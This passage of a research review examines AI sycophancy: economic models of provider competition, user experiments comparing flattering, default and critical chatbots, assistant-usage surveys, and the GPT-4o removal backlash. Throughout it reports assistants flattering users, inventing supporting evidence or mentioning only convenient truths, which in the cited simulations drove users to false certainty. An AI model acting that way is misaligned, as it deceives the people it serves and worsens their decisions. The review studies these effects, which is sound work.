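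The researchers tested the averaging assumption by writing one prompt that described an ordinary person's moral intuitions and generating 100 reworded versions of it. A language model scored 1,000 moral scenarios using each prompt. The best weighted mixture of the 100 versions matched the original prompt's scores with about 52% less error than the best single version. The researchers also simulated small markets of up to six providers, in which users did at least as well as the theory predicted and often gained substantially when a second provider entered.

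But the assumption may not hold for flattery. Random errors tend to cancel out, but not errors that all the providers share. If every provider benefits when users hear that they are right, every weighted average of the providers' interests also favours telling them so. A training reform might remove a shared bias that came from training on approval, but competition for users could create a new one. In the theory, providers care about what the user does and gain nothing from being chosen, whereas a company that sells subscriptions wants users to choose it.

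This difference might not matter if users chose as the theory describes. A provider that only wanted customers would still have to offer the most useful assistant to get them. So the result depends mainly on what users can judge.

The user in this theory has to know how good her decisions would be with each assistant, averaged over all the questions she will ask. Liking the answers or checking a few facts isn't enough. She must know how each assistant chooses what to tell her and draw the right conclusions from its answers. Her payoff depends only on what she does and how the world is, so she gains nothing from hearing that she was right. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is highly stylised and assumes users make the best possible use of the assistants.

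A company might spend a month testing coding assistants on its own software and then sign a contract for the one that performed best. Someone choosing an assistant for advice about their marriage can't run a similar test, because they won't see how things would have gone with different advice.

In the follow-up paper *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to many users with different interests. They found that if providers can tailor their assistants to individuals, competition can leave every user nearly as well off as they would be with an aligned assistant that has only the information all the providers share. If each provider must offer the same assistant to everyone, there can be equilibria in which users learn almost nothing. For example, a provider might withhold useful information from everyone because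 it dislikes what some users would do with it.

Personalisation looks more worrying in other cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that giving models a profile of the user made inappropriate agreement more common. Similarly, a newspaper that could print a separate edition for every reader could slant each one towards that reader's beliefs. In all these cases, personalisation lets providers give each user more of whatever that user selects for. This helps users who can identify the best assistant for them, but it also makes it easier to flatter users who choose by how much they like the answers.

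### How well can users detect flattery?

Users who don't know about flattery can be misled even if they reason perfectly. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) consider a person who tells an assistant about a hunch and receives examples that fit it. The person treats the examples as independent evidence and becomes more confident, but the assistant would have produced examples to fit any other hunch just as readily. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over all the hunches people might start with, the probability of holding each one is the same after the conversation as before it. People therefore become more certain without getting closer to the truth as a group.

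In one experiment, 557 people tried to work out the rule behind a set of three numbers. Everyone started with 2-4-6, and the rule was that all three numbers must be even. Over three rounds, participants told a chatbot their guess and received a new example. Of those who used a default assistant, a commercial model with no added instruction about how much to agree, 5.9% found the rule. The figure was similar, 8.4%, when the researchers told the model to give examples that confirmed the guess, but rose to 29.5% when the examples were random sets of even numbers, unrelated to the guess.

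The default assistant may have offered 8-10-12 because it is a natural example for someone who thinks the numbers go up by two, not because it was trying to please them. Either way, the person can't easily notice the problem. The random examples were more useful but may have been less pleasant to deal with. Of the participants who received them, 16.1% didn't give a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who received confirming examples. There could be other reasons for this, but a developer that measured only how many people finished a conversation would probably favour the confirming version.

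Telling users about flattery helps but doesn't fully protect them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who update their beliefs perfectly on evidence. Each user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one. In every round, she expresses an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of supporting the truth. A flattering reply reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion she just expressed, even if it is made up. An impartial reply reports one of the two pieces at random.

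The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each rate of flattery and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim. With an impartial chatbot, this almost never happened. When the user didn't know the chatbot could flatter, it happened more often as the share of flattering replies grew, reaching half of all conversations when every reply was flattering. Even a chatbot that flattered in one reply out of ten misled users significantly more often than an impartial one.

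An informed user knows that the chatbot may be flattering her and estimates how often it does so as the conversation goes on. She becomes certain of the false claim far less often, in about 1% of conversations or fewer. This is roughly the rate to expect from probability theory, since someone who starts undecided and accurately understands how the chatbot works can't become 99% sure of a falsehood more than about 1% of the time, averaged over the rates of flattery she thinks possible. But when between 10% and 50% of replies are flattering, she is still misled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, she notices the pattern and stops trusting the chatbot.

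Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that could report only true evidence but could choose which piece to mention. It misled unaware users less often than a chatbot that made things up, but it misled informed users more often, probably because selected truths are harder to recognise as flattery than inventions.

This is compatible with Collina and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees users a good result on average, not in every conversation. The simulated users also had only one chatbot, so they couldn't switch to a better one. The results suggest that if they could, informed users would probably abandon an assistant that always flattered them, because they would notice. They would be more likely to keep one that flattered them only sometimes, or only by leaving out inconvenient facts. Competition for well-informed users might therefore make flattery subtler without getting rid of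 it.

Users could also learn from experience, but this takes longer with more options. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models platforms that compete to recommend products and can exaggerate how well their products suit the user. If nobody checks these claims, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims a perfect match, so users learn nothing from the claims and may as well choose at random.

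In the same model, users can do better if they learn the true value of each product after using it and then discount the claims of platforms that exaggerated. But each purchase tests only one platform, so the number of purchases they need grows in proportion to the number of platforms. Suppose a user's current platform offers products worth 0.5, one of 19 others offers products worth 1, the rest offer products worth nothing, and all of them claim to offer 1. If she tries the others one by one to find the best, her first ten purchases will be worth less on average than if she had stayed with her current platform. In an experiment based on Amazon data, checking platforms' credibility helped, but users still did worse on average than if they had stayed with their original platform.

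A buyer in this model finds out exactly how good each product was. People who use an assistant to write software get feedback almost as clear, since the software either works or doesn't. For them, choice may well favour honest assistants. People who ask for advice about a quarrel usually get no such feedback. Even if they want the truth, they may pick a flattering assistant because its agreement looks like good judgement, as in Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory of reputation.

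Better feedback might not help people who enjoy agreement. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, readers buy slanted newspapers even though they know how slanted each one is.

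## Do people prefer an assistant that agrees with them?

People might reward an agreeable assistant because they enjoy agreement or because they mistake it for good judgement. Both explanations assume that they prefer such an assistant to a franker one. Several research teams have tested this by having people talk to assistants that agree to different degrees and then asking what they thought of them. The participants were mostly American adults, recruited and paid through the website Prolific.

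The results seem to conflict, largely because the teams compared flattering assistants with different baselines. Default assistants already agree with users a lot. People dislike much less agreement than that, but there is little sign that they want more, at least outside conversations about their own lives.

### Advice about personal problems

Cheng and colleagues published three experiments with 2,405 people in *Science* in 2026. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as a time when they had excluded someone, and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. The chatbot had two versions, both running on GPT-4o, that differed only in the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally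 acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

People who talked to the approving chatbot rated its answers about 9% higher in quality. They trusted its competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more. They rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher, or about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right, and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends.

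In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from Reddit and read a single approving or critical reply. Flattery raised ratings here too. In one of these experiments, the researchers told some participants that a person wrote the reply and others that an AI did. People rated the supposedly human replies more highly, but an approving reply swayed their view of the dispute about as much under either label.

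Participants don't seem to have noticed the bias. Many described the approving chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and Cheng and colleagues found that people mentioned objectivity about as often after talking to it as after the critical one. In the experiment with the labels, flattery had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. This resembles Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory, where an audience takes agreement as a sign of quality.

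The critical chatbot, though, had to disapprove of whatever the user had done, so some of the preference may be a dislike of unfair criticism. The approving chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial assistants do. So people prefer something like today's level of flattery to steady disapproval, but they may or may not want more flattery. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because they found that people often read neutral answers as approval.

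*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral assistant. In the last of its five experiments, 500 people had a short conversation with each of three assistants about a personal situation they wanted advice on. The flattering assistant supported the user's views. The neutral one offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and the challenging one questioned the user's reasoning and gave counterarguments. All three ran on the same version of GPT-4o, with the same instructions about tone and formatting. Participants saw them only as Models A, B and C, in random order.

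The researchers then asked people which assistant they would most want to keep talking to, and 54.6% chose the flattering one. Random choice would have given about 33%. Neither the topic nor the order of the conversations made a significant difference.

People who chose the flattering assistant were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than anyone else to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often said that it gave the most objective advice. These answers fit Mullainathan and Shleifer's theory that readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed better than they fit the idea that people mistake agreement for quality. Still, 45.4% of people chose one of the two assistants that didn't flatter them.

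The neutral assistant was less agreeable than the default one people are used to. GPT-4o's ordinary answers contain a good deal of validation, so the researchers used a second model call to remove it before participants saw the reply. The flattering version beat this neutral assistant, but it might have done less well against a default one, which the experiment did not include.

Political conversations may work similarly. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments in which people discussed issues such as gun control with a flattering or a disagreeable chatbot, while a control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The experiments appear to be those of Rathje and colleagues. Batista and Griffiths report that participants in that work rated the flattering answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use them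 again.

### How people feel after three weeks

Most of these experiments cover a single conversation, and people could tire of flattery over time. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with 1,364 people over three weeks. They assigned each person to the flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or to a group that used no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each. The conversations were about something possibly unwise that the user was considering or had already done, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. The researchers chose these topics because an assistant that simply approved could do real harm.

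Over the three weeks, people did not tire of the flattering assistant. Compared with people who had the neutral or challenging assistant, they felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice. Of these measures, only feeling understood grew over time. It grew with the neutral assistant too, but it started higher and rose faster with the flattering one. The assistants kept no memory of earlier conversations, so the growth can't have come from their storing more information about the user.

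By the end, people felt almost as understood by the flattering assistant as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.56 for the neutral assistant. Users of the flattering assistant were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. In their statistical analysis, the researchers found that feeling understood accounted for about 59% of this shift, and they found no sign that greater certainty contributed.

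These effects are small: the difference in where people would turn for advice, for instance, was 0.37 points out of seven. The study also can't show whether people would have kept using the assistants without being paid, because participants earned a bonus for completing all 12 sessions. About 84% completed them, with no significant difference between the three assistants, but the bonus may have kept some people using a challenging assistant they would otherwise have given up on.

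The flattering assistant left users slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral one did (5.51 against 5.70 points out of seven), although they spent about as much time with others. Users may not have connected this with the assistant, so it probably did not put them off using it.

### Do people want more than the default?

If people's liking for flattery had no limit, a developer could always gain users by adding more. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested for such a limit in a study of 1,510 people. Each participant made 10 decisions from a set of 30 that economists and psychologists often study. Some had a correct answer, such as working out a taxpayer's bill. Others depended on the person's preferences, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger or how to divide money between a savings account and an investment fund. Many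 of the decisions affected participants' earnings.

For each decision, people first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes before deciding. The researchers designed the baseline chatbot to behave like ChatGPT, and found it about as sycophantic as other commercial models. The more flattering version had one extra instruction, to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

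The instruction worked. In an average conversation, 62% of the considerations the baseline chatbot raised supported the way the person was already leaning, compared with 77% for the more flattering version. The more flattering version also agreed with people more and complimented them more in all 30 tasks.

After each conversation, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it was on five-point scales, then said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation. They knew the researchers would act on one of these choices for a random 1% of participants, so they had some reason to answer truthfully.

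People liked the more flattering version slightly less. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, compared with an average rating of about 3.5. They asked to use it again 1.5 percentage points less often, compared with an average of 65%. This last difference falls just short of statistical significance. Its margin of error runs from about three points less often to roughly no difference, so any preference for the more flattering chatbot is probably very small.

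The underlying model mattered more than flattery. Half of the chatbots ran on GPT-4o and half on GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model. People asked for the GPT-5.2 chatbots again 5.6 points more often, more than three times the difference that flattery made.

Conlon and Schwardmann also found that talking to the baseline chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings, even though the chatbot mostly gave reasons to follow them. This may explain why extra flattery did not help. The gap between the decisions of people who initially leaned one way and those who leaned the other shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and it shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks. Before publishing, the researchers asked 249 experts to predict the result, and 82% expected the advice to push people further toward their initial leanings.

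This is probably because someone leaning towards an option has already thought of the reasons for it, so a chatbot that raises even a few opposing points tells them something new. On decisions with a correct answer, people who used the baseline chatbot made errors about 0.12 standard deviations smaller than those of people who had no chat. The more flattering chatbot raised fewer opposing points, and the gap between the two groups hardly changed after people talked to it. If participants valued the chatbot for what it added to their own thinking, the extra flattery made it a worse product.

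However, the experiment may understate how much people enjoy flattery in other settings. The chatbots usually answered in about two sentences, so any extra support left less room for information. Few people take much pride in pricing a lottery ticket correctly, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery could have stronger effects on decisions that involve someone's identity or ego. They also had no version less sycophantic than the baseline, so they could test the effect of increasing flattery but not of reducing it.

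Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested both directions using four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. The default version had no added instructions. The objective version was instructed to judge claims on their merits, point out faults in the user's reasoning and change its position only for good reason, while remaining respectful. A mildly flattering version looked for reasons the user might be right and criticised very gently. A strongly flattering version put agreement ahead of accuracy.

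The researchers assigned each of 200 people to one of the four assistants. Participants discussed three policy questions with it, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and then rated it on five-point scales. After statistical adjustment, the objective assistant scored lower than the default by 0.78 points on respect, 0.64 on satisfaction and 0.52 on trust. Neither flattering version scored significantly differently from the default on any of the three.

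The objective assistant got the lower scores, though it was the most reliable in other tests. When Naveed and Fain had each version answer factual questions and then challenged its answers repeatedly, the objective assistant still had 81.9% right at the end, compared with 59.6% for the default and 8.7% for the strongly flattering version. But the people rating the assistants were discussing matters of opinion, where they wouldn't have seen these failures, so their ratings don't show that they would have preferred an assistant they knew to be wrong.

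The experiment had only about 50 people per assistant, too few to detect a difference as small as the one that Conlon and Schwardmann found. It can rule out a large preference for extra flattery, at least in policy discussions. Both teams started from a single assistant's behaviour, and some extra flattery might have helped a less agreeable model.

In a separate experiment, Naveed and Fain had 198 people write two emails, such as a complaint to a landlord about noisy neighbours, and revise them after getting an assistant's feedback. People with the objective assistant added about 15 words on average, compared with about 9 for those with the default. The final emails were about equally good with either assistant. People also exchanged a similar number of messages with each assistant, both here and in the policy discussions, so a developer that looked only at conversation length would have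 missed the difference in how much people liked the assistants.

### Confidence is a poor guide to usefulness

Users can only reward good advice if they can recognise it. In their number-rule experiment, Batista and Griffiths asked participants how confident they were in their guesses, on a scale from 0 to 100, but not how much they liked the chatbot. People who used the default chatbot became 5.4 points more confident over the three rounds, although few of them found the rule. People who received random examples found it far more often, but became 56.8 points less confident.

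The random examples helped because they kept contradicting people's guesses, which is probably unpleasant. If people had rated the chatbots, they might well have given the lowest rating to the one that taught them the most.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the more flattering chatbot made participants surer of their decisions than the baseline chatbot did, but it seemed to reduce their errors by less. Participants rated it slightly less useful, so people don't always give a better rating to whatever makes them feel more certain. These participants talked to both versions over the course of an hour and could compare them, whereas Batista and Griffiths's participants each saw only one.

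Losing confidence may still put people off. In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, people became less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of conversations with the objective assistant and 3.6% of those with the default. The researchers did not test whether this caused the lower ratings. The drop in confidence could equally mean that the objective assistant was doing its job, since a good counterargument ought to make someone less sure.

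### What people say they want

People rarely say they want a flattering assistant. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value when asked what they expected of AI. But participants in Naveed and Fain's own study were less satisfied with the assistant instructed to be accurate.

To examine this gap, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people to describe a personal situation and rate how important various kinds of support would be if they discussed it with either someone close to them or an AI. People cared much more about emotional support and having their strengths recognised when they imagined talking to someone close. They rated practical advice and new perspectives as about equally important from either. They said they mostly wanted information from AI.

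The researchers then had 391 other people discuss their situation with either the flattering or the neutral assistant. The flattering one scored higher on emotional support and on recognising people's strengths, which people say they mainly want from other humans, but no higher on practical advice. When 500 people later chose between assistants, most picked the flattering one, mostly because it made them feel understood.

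People can sincerely ask for the truth and still prefer an assistant that agrees with them. Someone who thinks the assistant is both honest and on their side has no reason to see a conflict, and many of Cheng and colleagues' participants described the flattering chatbot as honest. The questions also differ, because someone answering a survey about what AI should be like is judging a product, while someone who has just described a painful argument with their sister is judging how the conversation felt.

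The gap between what people say and what they choose may also be smaller than it looks, because most of the evidence on choice is self-reported too. Cheng and colleagues asked how likely people were to return, and Ibrahim and colleagues asked whom they would want to keep talking to. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, where people's choice of chatbot could determine which one they got, they leaned very slightly towards the less flattering version. But the stakes were low, since the choice counted for only one participant in a hundred and affected a single short conversation.

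### Why the experiments disagree

The results are easier to compare when arranged by how agreeable the assistants were at the start and end of each comparison.

| Change in the assistant | Researchers | Subject | What people thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always critical to roughly default | Cheng and colleagues | A conflict in their own life | 13% higher stated likelihood of using it again |
| Objective to default | Naveed and Fain | Policy questions | Satisfaction 0.64 points higher out of five |
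| Neutral or challenging to flattering | Ibrahim and colleagues | A personal problem | 54.6% chose the flattering version |
| Default to strongly flattering | Naveed and Fain | Policy questions | No significant difference |
| Default to more flattering | Conlon and Schwardmann | Economic decisions | Chosen again 1.5 points less often |

Experiments found clear gains for flattery only when they compared it with an assistant less agreeable than the default. When they compared it with the default assistant, people were indifferent or slightly preferred the default. Much of the apparent disagreement among the results therefore comes from the choice of comparison.

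The experiments also differed in subject. The clearest evidence that people prefer flattery came from experiments about their own conflicts and worries, while the slight evidence against it came from one about economic decisions, some of which had a right answer. People in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment said they wanted to talk to an AI more often about complex decisions and those with a correct answer, and less often about decisions that involved morality or other people's behaviour. This suggests they mainly wanted help getting something right, which flattery doesn't provide.

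But the subject and the starting point changed together, so it's hard to say how much each matters. Nobody has yet given people with a personal problem a choice between a default assistant and a more flattering one. That experiment would show whether people want more flattery when they talk about their own lives or only object to getting less than usual.

Tone is another possible explanation. Sun and Wang (2025) separated it from substance in an experiment with 224 people, using a chatbot that was either complimentary or neutral and that either moved towards the user's opinion or kept its own. The chatbot lost trust when it paid compliments and moved towards the user's opinion, but gained trust when it did so in a neutral manner. Obvious flattery may make people suspicious, while agreement in a neutral tone can pass for independent judgement. This would explain why people in Cheng and colleagues'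 experiments called responses fair that in effect flattered them.

In one of their experiments with written scenarios, Cheng and colleagues also varied tone, making some replies sound like a close friend and others like a machine. The friendly style made no significant difference to how far people thought they were in the right, though flattery added less to their trust in the chatbot's integrity when the style was friendly. So the effects seem to come mostly from the substance of the reply, and a friendly style doesn't necessarily make flattery more appealing.

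Naveed and Fain could not separate the effects of tone and substance because their instructions changed both. Their objective assistant lost more points on respect than on anything else, even though it was told to be respectful. Some users may have found it blunt. If so, an assistant could lose fewer points by disagreeing just as often but more tactfully. But if people mind the disagreement itself, a more tactful tone won't help much.

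### Does liking peak near today's default?

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already offer about as much validation as users want. In the drift model, this would put the default close to the level of agreement users prefer, so raising or lowering it would lose users.

Naveed and Fain's figures allow a rough check of how much agreement people like best. In a test of how often a model agrees with a user's stated opinions, the objective version agreed 54.8% of the time, the default 71.7% and the strongly flattering version 89.5%. The drift model assumes that liking follows a parabola, and a parabola through the three adjusted satisfaction scores peaks at about 78% agreement. Using respect scores instead puts the peak at about 81%. Both peaks are a little above the default's agreement rate. The true peak could be some way from either figure, because the scores for the default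 and the strongly flattering version were too close to tell apart, and the three assistants differed in more than how often they agreed.

If liking does peak there, competition for users would not push assistants towards ever more flattery. But a successful training reform would make an assistant less agreeable than today's default, and the experiments found that people give such assistants lower ratings. Users' preferences could then pull assistants back to roughly the level of flattery they have now.

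Naveed and Fain's results fit a plateau as well as a peak. People may like an assistant more as it becomes more agreeable, up to a point, and then stop caring. Participants rated their satisfaction with the default assistant at 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for a more flattering one to do better. If there is a plateau, a developer who added flattery beyond that point would neither gain nor lose favor with users.

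An average can also hide large differences between people, so a default that suits the average user could still leave many wanting something else. Almost half of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants preferred a neutral or challenging assistant on a personal problem, and some of those who chose the flattering one may have wanted even more flattery. Since assistants can adapt to individuals, the users who most want agreement could get far more of it than one would expect from the average.

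It's also unclear why the default would be so close to what people like. Developers may have found the level users prefer by training on their approval. In that case the preference came first and would survive a change in training. Or people may have got used to the assistants they have and judge others against them. If habit explains it, a reform adopted by every developer would gradually change what users expect and weaken the pull towards flattery. A developer that reformed alone would have a harder time, because its users could still compare it with more flattering rivals.

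No experiment has tested these explanations against each other, but Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study offers a hint. People with the neutral assistant felt slightly more understood by it over time, so they may have been getting used to one that didn't take their side. But this feeling grew faster among people with the flattering assistant, so the gap between the two groups widened.

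## Do users stay with or switch to assistants that flatter them?

A preference for flattery affects the market only if it changes which assistant people open, how often they come back or what they pay for. Researchers know less about these behaviors than about what people like, partly because AI companies hold the usage records.

### Using several assistants at once

AI enthusiasts commonly use several competing assistants side by side, which economists call multi-homing. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed users of seven assistants in late 2025. Of the 170 people who gave complete answers about their use, 82.4% had used at least two assistants in the previous six months, and 52.9% had used at least three.

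Most people probably use fewer assistants than the respondents to this survey, who used an average of 2.8 of the seven. The researchers recruited mainly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks, and nearly 80% of respondents used AI daily. The researchers also cite a larger survey from early 2025, in which the research organisation Rethink Priorities questioned nearly 2,000 US tech workers. In that survey, 82% used ChatGPT, 29% used Gemini and 16% used Claude. Since 91% used some assistant of this kind, each user had about 1.4 of those three on average.

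People who use several assistants can reward flattery without cancelling any of them. Someone might write code with one assistant and discuss their quarrels with a more sympathetic one. The coding assistant's company would keep its customer and lose only the conversations in which flattery matters most. Awan and colleagues asked how well each assistant performed at six kinds of task, but personal advice wasn't among them, so the survey can't show whether people divide their questions this way.

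Some respondents had changed their main assistant, usually from ChatGPT. Of the 14 who had switched to Claude, 11 had come from ChatGPT, as had 18 of the 21 who had switched to Gemini. Respondents weren't asked why they switched. Awan and colleagues call the barriers to switching negligible, but they infer this from how many assistants people use, and trying a second assistant is easier than moving months of conversations to it.

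### Habit, price and ability

The survey asked users how important nine possible reasons were in choosing each assistant. ChatGPT users rated its interface most important (4.06 out of 5), Claude users its suitability for their work (3.84), and DeepSeek users recommendations from other people (4.02). None of the nine reasons concerned tone or agreement. Flattery could still have influenced some ratings, because "answer quality" was on the list and Cheng and colleagues found that people rate approving replies as higher in quality.

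Habit seems to matter a lot. ChatGPT was the first AI assistant for 71.9% of its users in the survey, and 56.1% had used it for more than 18 months. Those who started with ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with it at 4.16 out of 5, compared with 2.82 for those who had tried another assistant first. People may get attached to the assistant they learn on. But some who had tried another assistant first may have kept ChatGPT only as a backup, and people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have left before the survey.

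Talking to an AI about personal matters may become a habit. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Five minutes with an AI made people more willing to choose an AI in future, even if they had originally wanted a human. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI daily, and their preferences moved towards AI only when the conversations were personal. The researchers didn't compare a flattering assistant with a franker one, so the habit may not depend on flattery. They also didn't test whether people become loyal to a particular company's assistant.

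Price also affects whether people say they would keep a subscription. Of 69 paying ChatGPT users in the survey, 43.5% said they would keep their plan if the price rose by 25%, or $5 on a $20 subscription. Another 20.3% would switch to a competitor, and the rest would downgrade or stop using AI tools. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, extra flattery barely changed how many people wanted the same chatbot again. The two questions are too different to compare directly, but flattery seems unlikely to matter more than price to most paying customers.

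Differences in ability between assistants may be getting harder to notice. Respondents gave Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek almost the same satisfaction score, between 3.78 and 3.80 on a five-point scale. If people think the leading assistants are about equally good, smaller differences such as tone could decide which one they use. However, a five-point scale may hide real differences. Developers also rated Claude above ChatGPT (4.07 against 3.73), although only 14 developers rated Claude.

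Many people also use whatever assistant is already in their phone or office software. The survey didn't cover this, but 47.7% of respondents had used Gemini and only 24.9% had used Claude, even though Gemini's users were less satisfied (3.51 against 3.80). Google's ability to build Gemini into its other products probably explains some of the gap in use. People who use an assistant because it is already there put little pressure on its maker either to flatter them or to stop flattering them.

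Shared politics could be another reason for choosing a chatbot, but the survey didn't ask whether users wanted one that shared their opinions. The nearest evidence is that the 26 surveyed users of Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's xAI, gave its content policy as their most important reason for choosing it, which suggests they wanted fewer refusals.

Of 170 respondents who described their main frustration, 38 mentioned made-up facts, 26 mentioned censorship and 5 mentioned sycophancy. People who don't notice flattery won't complain, so these numbers are a poor measure of how common it is. But they suggest that few of these users would leave an assistant because of flattery.

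### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI accidentally ran something like a natural experiment when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days and had a reputation for warmth and agreeableness, while many users found GPT-5 colder. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from the consumer product the same day (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*).

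Complaints filled the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit almost at once. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, some users had lost a workflow built around a particular model, and others a source of emotional support. Within a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways, NE Herald reported.

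Altman said in another post that day, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Plus subscribers could go back to GPT-4o and that OpenAI would watch usage when deciding how long to keep it. Days later GPT-4o returned to the model menu for all paying customers, and VentureBeat reported Altman's promise of "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Free users had to subscribe to get it back.

Some of the early anger may have been about a technical fault rather than personality. Altman also explained in his post that the system that chooses between versions of GPT-5 had broken for part of the previous day, which made the new model seem much less capable than it was.

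On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good. OpenAI (2026) said it had brought the model back because some subscribers wanted more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to other models, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The company said that newer models now had a better personality and more settings for adjusting it, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The retirement took effect on 13 February, although business and education customers could use GPT-4o in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

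The 0.1% figure understates how many people wanted GPT-4o. OpenAI counted all of ChatGPT's users, but only paying users could choose the model. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. From late September, ChatGPT could also move sensitive or emotional conversations to another model whatever the user had picked, which made GPT-4o less useful to people who relied on it for support. Even so, the great majority of paying users did not use GPT-4o every day.

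Platformer reported Altman's view that few people had intense relationships with individual models, yet their protests kept GPT-4o available for six more months. When a product gets worse, customers can leave or complain, which the political economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice. The protesters mostly complained. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) studied 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o and found that only 2.3% of those with enough text to classify were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another service. This data can't show how many users OpenAI lost, because people who quietly left for a competitor wouldn't appear in it.

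### Attachment and the wish for agreement

People can miss an assistant's humour, or the way it helped them write, without wanting it to agree with them, so the protest was not necessarily a demand for flattery.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o and about 13% described depending on it for work. Users talked about the model as a particular individual. One wrote of an assistant called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others objected to losing the right to choose. Among the 31 posts that used words like "forced", 51.6% made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the other posts.

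In Wu's eight-month study, 22,879 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 36.7% mentioned trust or a relationship, 30.6% mentioned the model's style or the quality of its answers, and 29.3% mentioned users' rights. Posts could have two reasons, so these groups overlap.

Neither study counted how many people wanted GPT-4o because it agreed with them. Wu's category for style includes naturalness, understanding of context and empathy, and someone who praises a model's empathy may partly mean that it took their side. Some of the users Lai quotes valued support without judgement, which a flattering assistant provides. But a frank assistant with the same memory and manner might have satisfied many of these users. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) suggests other motives. After GPT-5's release, 1,332 posts in its sample from the Reddit forum were complaints about the new model, the loss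 of GPT-4o or missing conversations, and only about 30% of them involved therapy, companionship or other emotional use.

The users who protested were also unusual. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270. In August 2025 Altman said GPT-5 would get a warmer personality that was "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o", according to TechRadar's *GPT-4o and older LLMs restored for paid ChatGPT users*. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also preferred the newer GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o.

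A more flattering competitor might win over users who want agreement, but it would gain little by flattering users who are attached to one particular model, because they can't get that model elsewhere. But their attachment makes it harder for the developer to change the model, including by making it more candid. A company that adopted a training reform could therefore face a backlash even if no competitor gained customers.

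### Shopping without leaving the provider

Users can also choose between answers inside one product. ChatGPT has long offered paying users a menu of models, and GPT-5 came with five built-in personalities, according to Maginative's *ChatGPT Just Got a Major Upgrade With GPT-5 and More Customization*. OpenAI has since added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Users can write custom instructions for how the assistant should behave, and the assistant may remember what they said in earlier conversations. They can also ask for a new answer, reword the question, or push back until the assistant changes its answer.

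A chatbot user can often get a different opinion by asking the same model again, whereas bond issuers had to approach several agencies to find a favourable rating. Suppose a model endorses a user's mistaken claim 30% of the time, as in the earlier example, and its answers are independent. The probability that it agrees at least once in k attempts is 1 − 0.7^k, which is about 66% for three attempts and 83% for five. In that example, picking the most agreeable of five different models raised the rate only to about 36%.

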